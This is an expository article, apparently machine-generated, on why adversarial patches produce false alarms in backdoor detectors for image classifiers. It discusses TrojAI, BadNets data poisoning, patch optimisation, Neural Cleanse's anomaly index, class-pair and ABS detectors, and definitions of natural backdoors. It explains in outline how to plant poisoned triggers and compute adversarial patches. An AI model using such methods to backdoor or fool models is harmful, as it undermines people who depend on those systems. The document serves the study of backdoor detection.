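# Adversarial patches as false positives in neural-network backdoor detection

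## Adversarial patches, backdoor triggers and two kinds of false alarm

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives a wrong answer, which the attacker chose in advance, when an input contains a particular pattern called the trigger. Companies and public bodies often use models that somebody else trained, and tests on ordinary inputs do not reveal a backdoor. Researchers have therefore built backdoor detectors, programs that examine a trained model and estimate whether it contains one.

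Many backdoor detectors for image models look for a small pattern that pushes the model into one particular answer. Such patterns also exist for clean models, in which nobody has planted a backdoor. An attacker can compute a sticker, called an adversarial patch, that makes a clean classifier give the same wrong answer on many different pictures. A detector that finds such a patch may report that the clean model contains a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, describes false positives as a major issue throughout the programme and counts adversarial examples among the things that confuse detection.

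### How an adversarial patch works

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". The class with the highest probability becomes the label. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. During training, an algorithm goes through a large collection of labelled images and gradually changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct labels. The developer then fixes the weights and checks the classifier's accuracy on labelled images not used in training.

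A classifier can pass that check and still fail badly on images almost identical to ones it gets right. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that an imperceptible, carefully computed change to a test image can alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that the changes are small but deliberately worst-case, and that networks give the wrong answer with high confidence. To make such an image, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an original image x. For a chosen wrong class ŷ, the attacker looks for the image x̂ that maximises log P(ŷ | x̂) while no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. The attacker can do this with gradient descent, the usual method for training the weights.

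An adversarial example found in this way works on one image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, barely visible perturbations that cause a network to misclassify most natural images and also work well on other networks. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), the only technical difference from the one-image attack is that the attacker must use the same perturbation for every input. Perturbations vary in the share of images they work on, and there is no natural cutoff at which one becomes universal.

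A patch may change its pixels as much as it likes, provided that it stays inside a small region. The formula is

x′ = (1 − m) * x + m * p

where x is the original image, p is the patch pattern, and m is a mask with the value 1 on the pixels under the patch and 0 everywhere else. The asterisk means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the image stays as it was; inside it, the patch replaces the image completely. In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg applied the formula to images of 299 by 299 pixels with a square of 42 by 42, about 2% of the area. They computed fresh noise for each combination of image, target and position, and reached the confidence they wanted in 79% of the cases they tried. That noise could leave the range of valid pixel values, though, so nobody could have printed it.

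The patch that matters most for backdoor detection works on many images, and Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, showed how to make one. They start with a pattern, paste it onto a variety of training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and compute how probable the classifier makes the target class. They then alter the pattern's pixels to raise the average, and repeat. In symbols, they look for

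p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation, to patch p and pastes it onto image x at location l. E is the average over images, locations and transformations. The network's weights stay fixed. Because the average covers many images, a pattern that works only on one background scores poorly.

Their demonstration used a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. They also optimised a single patch against four classifiers and tried it on a fifth that they had no access to. It worked there too, but had to cover much more of the image than an attack on a single picture does. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control,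 was far less effective. Brown and colleagues suspect that patches work because a picture in a classification task may show several things but has only one correct label, so training favours whichever item stands out most, and a patch can stand out more than any real object.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley et al., 2021) varies the conditions under which patches are made and used, and finds that a patch's size strongly affects whether an attack succeeds.

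In both patch and trigger attacks, the source class is the true class of the attacked images ("banana" above), and the target class is the wrong class the attacker wants the model to predict ("toaster"). The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked images that the model assigns to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the model assigns the target label to a test image with the trigger on it. Read literally, this definition includes images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes and an accurate classifier, a pattern that has no effect would then score about 10%, so it is better to leave those images out.

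### How poisoning plants a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to tamper with the model itself, usually through its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, a web page by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives an example. The attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a collection of traffic-sign images, and labels each one "speed limit sign". Most stop signs in the collection still have the right label, so the classifier still learns to recognise ordinary stop signs. The yellow square distinguishes the mislabelled signs, so training can reduce the loss by linking the square to the speed-limit class. The attacker can then make the classifier mistake a real stop sign for a speed limit sign by sticking a yellow square on it.

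Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out this attack in *BadNets*. They used an object detector, which first locates signs in an image and then classifies them, and 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They tried three triggers, a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with these triggers, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

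In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the corner of the image was enough to trigger the backdoor. Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions, one for each ordered pair of different digits, and in every version at least 99.9% of the images with the trigger received the attacker's label. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A customer who judges a model by its accuracy on held-out images would have accepted these networks.

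The trigger in the stop-sign attack has a source class, since the attacker relabelled only stop signs. Other backdoors are global, meaning the trigger sends an image of any class to the target class. Drenkow and colleagues built a source-specific backdoor into an object detector, which labelled a person with a bull's-eye pattern "teddy bear" but still labelled anything else with the pattern correctly. Reese and colleagues explain that the TrojAI evaluators got this kind of selectivity by also putting the trigger on training images of other classes and leaving those labels correct. Otherwise the network might treat the pattern as a sign of the target class.

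### What separates a patch from a trigger

| | Adversarial patch | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker first acts | After training | Usually during training; sometimes later, by editing the weights |
| What the attacker changes | The input only | The model, and afterwards the input |
| Where the pattern comes from | A computation against the fixed weights | The attacker's own choice |
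| How reliable it is | Depends on the model, the target class, and the patch's size and position | Close to 100% ASR if the attacker trains it in well |

The third row describes an advantage for the backdoor attacker. Gu and colleagues point out that someone attacking a network without a backdoor has to use whatever pattern fools it, while a backdoor attacker can choose an inconspicuous one. They describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models".

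Reliability distinguishes adversarial patches from backdoor triggers less clearly than the table suggests. The TrojAI evaluators engineered their triggers to work nearly every time, but physical triggers, such as sunglasses or stickers, are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality, according to Abbasi and colleagues. A large enough adversarial patch, meanwhile, can be very reliable.

Attackers can also combine the two methods. Reese and colleagues mention research that used adversarial perturbations as triggers. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes AdvTrojan, an attack that needs both a poisoned model and a perturbation computed at test time. A pattern that affects only certain classes was not necessarily planted, either. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which presents a dataset for testing classifiers against patches, mentions a method for making patches that redirect images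 from only certain classes, much as a source-specific trigger does.

A behaviour is a backdoor only if somebody put it into the model. A detector that receives only the finished model must infer this history from the weights or from how the model behaves, and a backdoor and an adversarial patch can look alike in the model's behaviour. Reese and colleagues write that if a small pattern on the image causes strong misclassification, it could be either a trojan or an adversarial example.

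### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020 to find out whether software can detect a backdoor in a trained model. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme as a collaboration between IARPA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. NIST ran the tests. For each detection round, the evaluators trained a new collection of models, some clean and some poisoned, and published part of it so that competing research teams could develop detectors. They kept a second part, the test set, hidden on NIST's servers. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which ran on those servers without a network connection, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.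 Since a team could submit again roughly every twelve hours and tune its detector to the scores, the evaluators usually kept a third part, the holdout set, to check for overfitting. The image-classification round of June 2020 had 1,000 models for training, 100 for testing and 100 in the holdout set. The early image rounds used composite pictures, such as a traffic sign on a street scene with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later rounds added object detection, text, malware and other tasks, and by the end the evaluators had trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

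### How to count a detector's errors

A model-level detector classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored. A false positive is a clean model classified as backdoored, and a false negative is a backdoored model classified as clean. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that are false positives, and the false-negative rate is the share of backdoored models that are false negatives. The first TrojAI test set contained 50 clean models, so a detector that classified five of them as backdoored would have had a false-positive rate of 10%, regardless of how it classified the backdoored models.

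Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1, and a model counts as backdoored if its score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold flags more poisoned models but also more clean ones. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

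TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. According to Reese and colleagues, early detectors were often right at a threshold of 0.5 but still scored badly, and teams spent a good deal of time adjusting their probabilities or clipping them away from 0 and 1. The programme later made AUC its main measure. This solved the calibration problem, but AUC does not give the number of false alarms at any particular threshold. For example, a detector that gives every clean model a score of 0.6 and every poisoned model 0.9 has a perfect AUC of 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags every clean model as poisoned.

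The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many of the models are poisoned. If a detector has false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% each, and half of 1,000 models are poisoned, as in TrojAI, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only 10 of the 1,000 are poisoned, it flags 9 correctly and 99 wrongly, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. Nobody knows how common backdoors are among the models that people download or buy. If they are rare, a false-positive rate that looks tolerable in a competition could make a detector close to useless for screening.

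### Two ways for a patch to cause a false alarm

In one kind of false alarm, a detector flags a clean model because an adversarial patch works against it. The detector produces this patch itself through trigger inversion, which means searching for a possible trigger by optimising a pattern against the model. If it finds a small pattern that sends many images to one class, it reports a backdoor. The owner may then discard a sound model or try to repair it, and Reese and colleagues warn that repair always reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, in this case for no benefit. They call such weaknesses in clean models natural vulnerabilities. It is debatable whether reporting one is a mistake, because an attacker could exploit it.

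The other kind of false alarm occurs while a model is in use. An input-level detector, which checks each incoming image, may report a backdoor trigger when the model is clean and the image contains an adversarial patch. STRIP, an early example, blends the incoming image with others and measures how much the predictions vary. The method relies on the assumption that a trigger overrides an image's natural features, so an image is suspicious if the predictions hardly change. A toaster sticker like the one Brown and colleagues made could well have the same effect, since they optimised it to work on any background, although blending also fades the sticker.

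An alarm set off by an adversarial patch is partly correct, because somebody did tamper with the image and refusing it is the right response. But the diagnosis of a backdoor is wrong, which does harm if the operator then discards or retrains a clean model. The discussion below is mainly about the other kind of false alarm, in which the detector flags a clean model when there is no attacker at all.

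## How trigger inversion turns a patch search into a verdict

Trigger inversion always returns a pattern, even if nobody planted a trigger, so a detector also needs a rule for deciding which patterns count as evidence of a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reports a backdoor if the pattern for one class is much smaller than the patterns for the others.

Suppose somebody has trained a classifier to label any image containing a yellow square "speed limit". Adding the square to any image moves it into that class, so the smallest pattern that does this cannot be larger than the square. Wang and colleagues expect the smallest pattern for each of the other classes to be much larger, because it has to overcome the natural features of every image without help from a backdoor.

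The claim about the backdoored class is close to proven if the trigger works on all the images and the search finds the smallest pattern. The claim about the other classes is an assumption, because nothing in ordinary training forces clean classes to need large patterns, or patterns of similar size. A clean class that needs only a small pattern can cause a false alarm.

### One search for each class

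The person running Neural Cleanse needs the model, including its weights, and a set of correctly labelled clean images. The program takes one class at a time, treats it as the possible target class yₜ, and searches for a pattern that sends images of all other classes there. It puts the pattern on each image x with the same formula as a patch attack, except that the mask m can take any value between 0 and 1, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 is an even mixture of pattern and image. With Δ for the colours of the pattern and x′ for the result, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

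ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the target class a high probability. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values. A solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16. The number λ sets how much weight the size of the mask gets compared with success at changing the label. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in the target class.

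After the last class the program has one pattern per class, and it keeps their norms for the comparison.

### The same search as a patch attack, with a free mask

The loss ℓ for one image is −log P(yₜ | x′). Minimising its average over many images maximises the average log-probability of the target class, which is how Brown and colleagues made their toaster sticker. If λ were zero and the mask fixed, Neural Cleanse would be a patch attack.

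Brown and colleagues chose the patch's shape beforehand and optimised only its colours. Neural Cleanse also optimises the mask, so the pattern can take any shape, even scattered pixels. The size penalty then removes pixels that contribute little. The toaster sticker had to work at random places, sizes and angles, while a pattern from Neural Cleanse stays in the same place on every image. A fixed position suits a trigger that always sits in one corner. It also makes the search easier on a clean model, because the pattern only has to work in one spot.

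*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes universal adversarial perturbations as an attack that optimises the same loss as Neural Cleanse. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet, Neural Cleanse could find a trigger with a high success rate for any class, even one without a backdoor. A high success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and the verdict depends on the size of the mask.

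Wang and colleagues defined adversarial attacks as changes made for a single image that have no effect on other images. By that definition, a pattern that works on many images must be a backdoor. The definition leaves out universal perturbations and adversarial patches, which other researchers had already published and which are the attacks most likely to confuse the detector.

### From ten mask sizes to a verdict

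An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose a clean classifier has ten classes, and Neural Cleanse finds patterns for them with these mask norms:

45, 58, 62, 66, 68, 70, 72, 75, 77, 80

The median is 69, halfway between 68 and 70. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 24, 11, 7, 3, 1, 1, 3, 6, 8 and 11. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 6.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, which gives 9.64. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution.

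The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask norm from the median, divided by this scaled MAD. For the smallest mask it is 24 / 9.64 = 2.49. The program ignores unusually large masks and reports a backdoor if an unusually small one has an index above 2. It therefore reports this clean model as backdoored and identifies the class with the norm of 45 as the target.

If somebody had planted a small trigger, the 45 might instead be 24. The median and the MAD would stay the same, since neither depends on how far out the smallest value lies, but the index would rise to (69 − 24) / 9.64 = 4.67. Both models get the same verdict, although the smallest value is a much clearer outlier in the second.

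The index compares the classes of one model with each other. If every norm in the example were ten times smaller, every class would be far easier to attack, but the smallest would still score 2.49. A mask of norm 45 can also pass if the other norms are more spread out. With norms of 45, 50, 55, 62, 68, 70, 76, 83, 88 and 93, the median is again 69, but the scaled MAD is 20.76, so the smallest mask scores only 1.16. An attacker could use the pattern of norm 45 equally well against either model, but Neural Cleanse flags only the model whose other norms are closer together.

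### What an index above 2 means

Wang and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and about 2.3% lie more than two standard deviations below it.

That 2.3% applies to one class, but the program tests every class. If the ten norms of a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution with a known spread, the chance that at least one would fall below the limit would be 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. With 43 classes it would be about 63%. The true spread is unknown, and a MAD computed from only ten numbers estimates it only roughly, so extreme scores are even more common. Under the same assumptions, keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% would require a threshold of about 2.57 for ten classes and about 3.0 for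 43. The clean model in the example, which scored 2.49, would then pass, and the model that scored 4.67 would still be flagged.

Real mask norms need not follow a normal distribution, so these figures are only a guide. Wang and colleagues note that the norms cannot be negative and that their distribution is lopsided. One of their clean models, a face recogniser, had 1,283 classes. If its norms were normally distributed, about 29 classes would fall below the limit, but none did.

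The 95% is also not the probability that a model is backdoored, which depends partly on how common backdoors are among the models tested, as the earlier example with 1,000 models showed. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) nevertheless states that any model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored, and Wang and colleagues make a similar statement about an index above 3.

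Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors, especially those with large triggers. Wang and colleagues enlarged a square trigger in a traffic-sign classifier step by step. Once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the recovered mask was no smaller than those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2.

### Results on clean and poisoned models

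Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. They created four by poisoning the training data, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. One of these models recognised handwritten digits, one recognised traffic signs, and two recognised different sets of faces. The other two were face recognisers that an earlier research team had backdoored by modifying a trained model. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six models and below 2 for all the clean versions.

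The two face recognisers from the earlier team share one clean original, so the test included only five different clean models. All five passed, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The same test also produced false alarms about individual classes. In the poisoned face recogniser with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse reported the target class but also 23 classes that nobody had attacked. In one of the other face recognisers, it wrongly reported one class. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a practical problem. They argue that these classes really are more vulnerable than the rest, and report that retraining the model to ignore the recovered patterns reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But both models did contain a backdoor, so the overall verdict was still right, whereas a false alarm about any class in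 a clean model makes the verdict on the whole model wrong.

Neural Cleanse did worse in later tests on clean models. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), it flagged 6 of 10 clean MobileNet traffic-sign classifiers as backdoored, using a threshold of 2, which the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. Each classifier had 43 classes, and six in ten is close to the 63% expected for that many classes under a normal distribution. Strong patches are therefore not the only possible explanation for the alarms, though with only ten models the match may be a coincidence.

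In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) ran Neural Cleanse on 25 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. It wrongly flagged 4 as backdoored with settings close to the original, and 1, 6 and 7 with three other settings. They had changed the procedure somewhat, for instance by requiring a success rate of 80% instead of the 99% used by Wang and colleagues. They also mention that the developers of TABOR, a later detector, had found unusually small patterns in clean models too.

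### Four premises behind the false-alarm explanation

These results show that Neural Cleanse reports clean models, but not that adversarial patches are the reason. In the worked example, the pattern with a norm of 45 could be an unusually strong patch. It could also be an unremarkable pattern in a model whose other nine masks happened to be similar in size. The claim that adversarial patches cause a detector's false alarms rests on four premises:

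1. The clean model has a trigger-like patch, meaning a small pattern that sends many different images to one class.
2. The detector's search finds this patch.
3. The decision rule fails to reject it.
4. Cases of this kind account for the false alarms that people actually observe.

A researcher can show that a clean model has a trigger-like patch by attacking the model directly with patches about as large as real triggers and measuring the success rate on images not used in the optimisation. Without fresh images, the result can be misleading. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *ABS* that a search using very few images may find a small pattern that redirects all of them to a class with no backdoor. Such a pattern can cause a false alarm even if it would not work for an attacker.

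Whether the search finds an existing patch depends partly on its random starting point. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle in a CIFAR-10 classifier as a trigger for the class "airplane", then ran Neural Cleanse on that class from different starting points. About 60% of runs recovered something close to the rectangle, and the rest produced a shape that probably represented an airplane's wing, a natural feature of the class. Neural Cleanse could therefore flag a clean model on one run and pass it on another.

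The decision rule is easier to study, since anyone with a set of clean models can count how many score above the threshold. But a high count does not establish that patches caused the alarms. A researcher would also have to show that the flagged clean models have stronger patches than the clean models that pass, or that the alarms disappear when the patches do. Otherwise the cause could be something else, such as the number of classes or a failed search. Xiang and colleagues found that for some classifiers Neural Cleanse could not reach the required success rate for every class, and stopped only when the mask hit an upper limit. The resulting norms distorted the median, so the researchers removed them before computing the index.

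### Searching pair by pair

Neural Cleanse looks for a single pattern that works on all other classes, but an attacker may want to affect only one source class, as in the stop-sign attack. Wang and colleagues suggested searching separately for each pair of source and target classes, and tried this successfully on one digit classifier. The detector by Xiang and colleagues also works pair by pair, with a different decision rule designed to control the false-positive rate.

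A classifier with K classes has K(K − 1) ordered pairs of source and target classes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has 90. For each pair, the detector starts with a perturbation v of zero and adds it to clean images of the source class. It then changes v by gradient descent to raise the average probability of the target class, and stops when the classifier assigns at least 80% of the images to that class. The perturbation has no mask, so it can cover the whole image. The detector looks for triggers too faint for people to see, and measures the size of v by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

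The program then takes the reciprocal of each norm, so that a small perturbation gives a large number r. It fits a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to the values of r that it assumes are innocent. A backdoor with a single target class can affect at most K − 1 pairs. The program therefore sets aside the nine largest of the 90 values and fits the curve to the other 81, with an adjustment for the missing top end. Finally it calculates how likely a clean model would be to produce a largest value at least as extreme as the one observed:

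p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

G is the fitted cumulative distribution, the share of innocent pairs with a value up to r_max. The exponent adjusts for the number of pairs; the rule in Neural Cleanse makes no such adjustment for the number of classes. If p is below a chosen limit such as 0.05, the program reports a backdoor. At that limit, it reports one in a ten-class model only if fewer than 0.06% of innocent pairs would exceed the largest r. If the fitted curve is right, it will report backdoors in 5% of clean models.

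Xiang and colleagues compared their detector with Neural Cleanse on four groups of 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first group was clean. The second was backdoored with a faint four-pixel trigger, and the third and fourth with faint chessboard patterns over the whole image, using one source class in the third group and nine in the fourth. The table gives results for the main version of their detector and the four settings of Neural Cleanse.

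| Detector | Clean models reported, of 25 | Four pixels, one source class | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-pair detector | 0 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, L1 norm, λ = 1.5 | 4 | 36% | 16% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, L2 norm, λ = 1.5 | 7 | 56% | 64% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, L1 norm, λ = 1.0 | 6 | 40% | 28% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, L1 norm, λ = 1.5, 50% success required | 1 | 36% | 16% | 88% |

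The last three columns give the share of backdoors that each detector found. Neural Cleanse does well when the trigger affects every class, which is the case Wang and colleagues designed it for. For the chessboard trigger with one source class, no threshold separates Neural Cleanse's scores for the backdoored models from its scores for the clean ones. Xiang and colleagues tried five versions of the class-pair detector, and none flagged any of the 25 clean models. With the much looser limit of 0.2, the worst version flagged only two of them.

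Setting aside the largest values mainly helps the detector find backdoors. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 values, the detector still passed every clean model but found only about half of the backdoors, because the backdoored pairs had stretched a curve meant to describe pairs without a backdoor.

The detector flagged none of the 25 clean models, but this result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 11%, and all 25 had the same design, training data and training procedure. The comparison also concerns faint changes to an image, not patches. The original version of the detector missed a backdoor whose trigger replaced a small area of the image, the kind of trigger that most resembles an adversarial patch. A second version, which searches for a perturbation of the values inside the network's first layer, detected that backdoor and also flagged none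 of the 25 clean models.

Similar classes can still cause false alarms. If a classifier already mistakes some cats for dogs, the perturbation needed to move 80% of cats into the dog class will be smaller than usual. To correct for this, Xiang and colleagues estimate how large a perturbation would have produced the existing confusion and add that amount to the measured norm. The correction works only if the classifier confuses the two classes on ordinary images. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that two classes may be very similar even though the classifier rarely confuses them, and that such a pair might need as small a perturbation as a backdoored one. The statistical rule would then flag a clean model as backdoored because of a real weakness between two classes, and could not distinguish this weakness from a backdoor.

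### Starting from suspicious neurons

Liu and colleagues' detector, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), looks inside the network for signs of a backdoor before trying to reconstruct a trigger. A neuron is a unit that computes a number, its activation, from the outputs of the previous layer. Liu and colleagues assume that a backdoor leaves at least one neuron that can push the model towards the target class by itself, whatever the image shows.

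ABS looks for such neurons by running the model on a few ordinary images, at least one per class. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in the same layer at their observed values, and records how far the model's output for each class rises above its normal level. In an example from Liu and colleagues, raising a neuron's activation from its normal value of 20 to 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, and the model classifies a picture of an airplane as a car.

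Neurons in clean models can have strong effects too, so ABS applies two filters. For each class, it uses the smallest rise across the images, which removes neurons that matter only for certain images. It then ranks neurons by how much more they raise the top class than the second. A neuron that raises two classes equally probably represents a feature they share, and gets a low rank.

ABS runs a trigger inversion on each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, searching for a pattern with a small mask that raises the neuron's activation and changes the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. This should be difficult in a clean model, because many neurons respond to the same parts of an image and a pattern that activates one will disturb others. ABS then puts each pattern on images that the search did not use and measures how many change to the target class. It reports a backdoor if the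 success rate is unusually high compared with that of patterns made from 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model.

This procedure addresses two of the objections to Neural Cleanse. The search is guided by a neuron, so the outcome should depend less on the random starting point, and testing on unused images helps rule out patterns that work only on the images used to produce them. But a strong natural feature can meet the same conditions. In a few clean CIFAR-10 models, the best pattern looked like a deer's antlers and caused up to 80% of the test images to be classified as "deer".

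Liu and colleagues also ran ABS on 30 models from a public website, without knowing whether any of them contained a backdoor. Fifteen of the models estimated a person's age group. For one of these, ABS found a pattern that made the model put 88% of 1,000 test images into the group from 25 to 32, while the best patterns for the other fourteen reached at most 57%. The model's ordinary accuracy was 71%, slightly below the average of the others. Liu and colleagues called the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but the pattern alone was not enough to tell whether it had a backdoor or was only faulty.

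## What a natural backdoor is, and whether reporting one is an error

Whether Liu and colleagues' alarm about the age-group model was a false positive depends on what counts as a backdoor. If somebody poisoned the model, the alarm was correct. If ordinary training produced the weakness, some researchers would call the alarm a mistake, while others would say that ABS had found a real security problem. Researchers also name such weaknesses inconsistently, sometimes using the same term for different things.

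### What the terms mean

Reese and colleagues use the term "natural vulnerabilities" in clean models rather than "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model, and a model can be brittle without that intent. The older term still appears in several figures and in a chapter on language models.

They study two sources of natural vulnerability in image models: patches that an attacker computes against the trained model, and misleading associations that the model learns from its training data. For the second, they define a natural vulnerability as one or more input features that, when altered in a specific way, change the model's answer but not the true class.

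Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, prefer the term "natural backdoor". For them a trigger is any fixed transformation of the input, such as pasting on a patch or applying a colour filter. A model has a backdoor vulnerability if it meets four conditions:

1. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
2. The trigger moves inputs into the target class.
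3. The same trigger works on most inputs from the source class, or from all classes if the attack is universal.
4. A person would still put the altered input in its original class.

Nobody can calculate the fourth condition, so in practice Tao and colleagues limit how much the trigger may change the image:

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here g(x) is the image x with the trigger applied, h converts an image into the form in which the change is measured, Φ is a distance, and β is the limit. For a patch, the distance is the number of changed pixels. The four conditions do not depend on where the weakness came from. A backdoor vulnerability is injected if somebody tampered with the model or its training, and natural otherwise. Tao, Cheng and colleagues renamed natural backdoors "inherent backdoors" in a 2024 conference version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*.

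Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, use "natural backdoor" differently, for a backdoor whose trigger is an everyday object already present in the photographs. They search large photo collections for objects that often appear beside other things, such as jeans, doormats and chain-link fences. To turn jeans into a trigger, they take photographs that show jeans with a guitar, a motorcycle or an umbrella, and change the labels to the target class. In their main test on one collection, relabelled photographs made up a fifth of the training set, and the resulting models put 68% of test images containing the trigger object into the target class. Without relabelling, the figure was 0%.

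The objects in these photographs are natural, but someone has to falsify the labels, so these are injected backdoors with ordinary-looking triggers. They are more relevant to missed backdoors than to false alarms, since Wenger and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse identified the right target class in only 16% of their models.

### Four hard cases

Suppose somebody covers 80% of a cat picture with a picture of a dog, and a clean classifier answers "dog". A person would probably say "dog" too, so this is not a backdoor on either view. The case is less clear when the dog covers only 50%. The composite attack, a known way to plant a backdoor, uses a mixture of two ordinary images as the trigger, and Tao and colleagues therefore accept triggers that fill half the picture. In their tests on clean models, these triggers worked on 99.95% of images on average. They find this unsurprising because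 half of another image is very likely to change the answer. A person might also hesitate over the right label, so the high success rate is weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

Suppose a search on a clean ImageNet classifier finds a 25-by-25-pixel pattern that resembles the beak of a junco, a small songbird, and that the classifier labels 78% of hummingbird pictures "junco" when the pattern is added. The pattern covers about 1.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so a person would still see a hummingbird. The classifier has a natural backdoor in Tao and colleagues' sense if 78% is high enough to meet their second and third conditions, for which they set no general cut-off. Under a definition that requires tampering, it has no backdoor. A beak is a reasonable clue for telling the two birds apart, but the classifier gives it too much weight.

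Reese and colleagues describe a classifier that labels aerial photographs by the type of facility they show. Schoolyards often have a playing field and military bases seldom do, so the classifier may learn to treat a playing field as a sign of a school and may mistake a base that has one for a schoolyard. This is a natural vulnerability, because the field does not turn the base into a school. An army that knew this could build a playing field to disguise a base. Whether the vulnerability is also a natural backdoor depends on whether adding a field would make the classifier mislabel most bases.

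In the last case, an attacker strengthens a natural weakness. Suppose a pattern already works on 40% of images in a clean model, and the attacker retrains the model until the pattern works on all of them. By the tampering definition, a detector that reports the pattern as a backdoor is wrong before the retraining and right after it. For Tao and colleagues, the retraining only makes an existing weakness more reliable. A detector that dismisses patterns because they resemble natural features could miss this backdoor, since the attacker may have started from a natural feature on purpose.

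### The argument that the alarm is an error

The argument for counting the alarm as an error has three premises:

1. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model.
2. When a backdoor detector raises an alarm, it claims that the model contains a backdoor.
3. Nobody has planted anything in a clean model.

An alarm about a clean model is therefore false, even if a strong patch caused it. TrojAI scored detectors this way, using the evaluators' record of which models they had poisoned. TABOR's developers also treated misleading patterns as false alarms to remove. *EX-RAY* (2021), which presents a method for telling injected backdoors from natural features, takes the same view. According to Tao and colleagues, it found that natural backdoors cause scanners to flag many benign models, and classed those reports as false positives.

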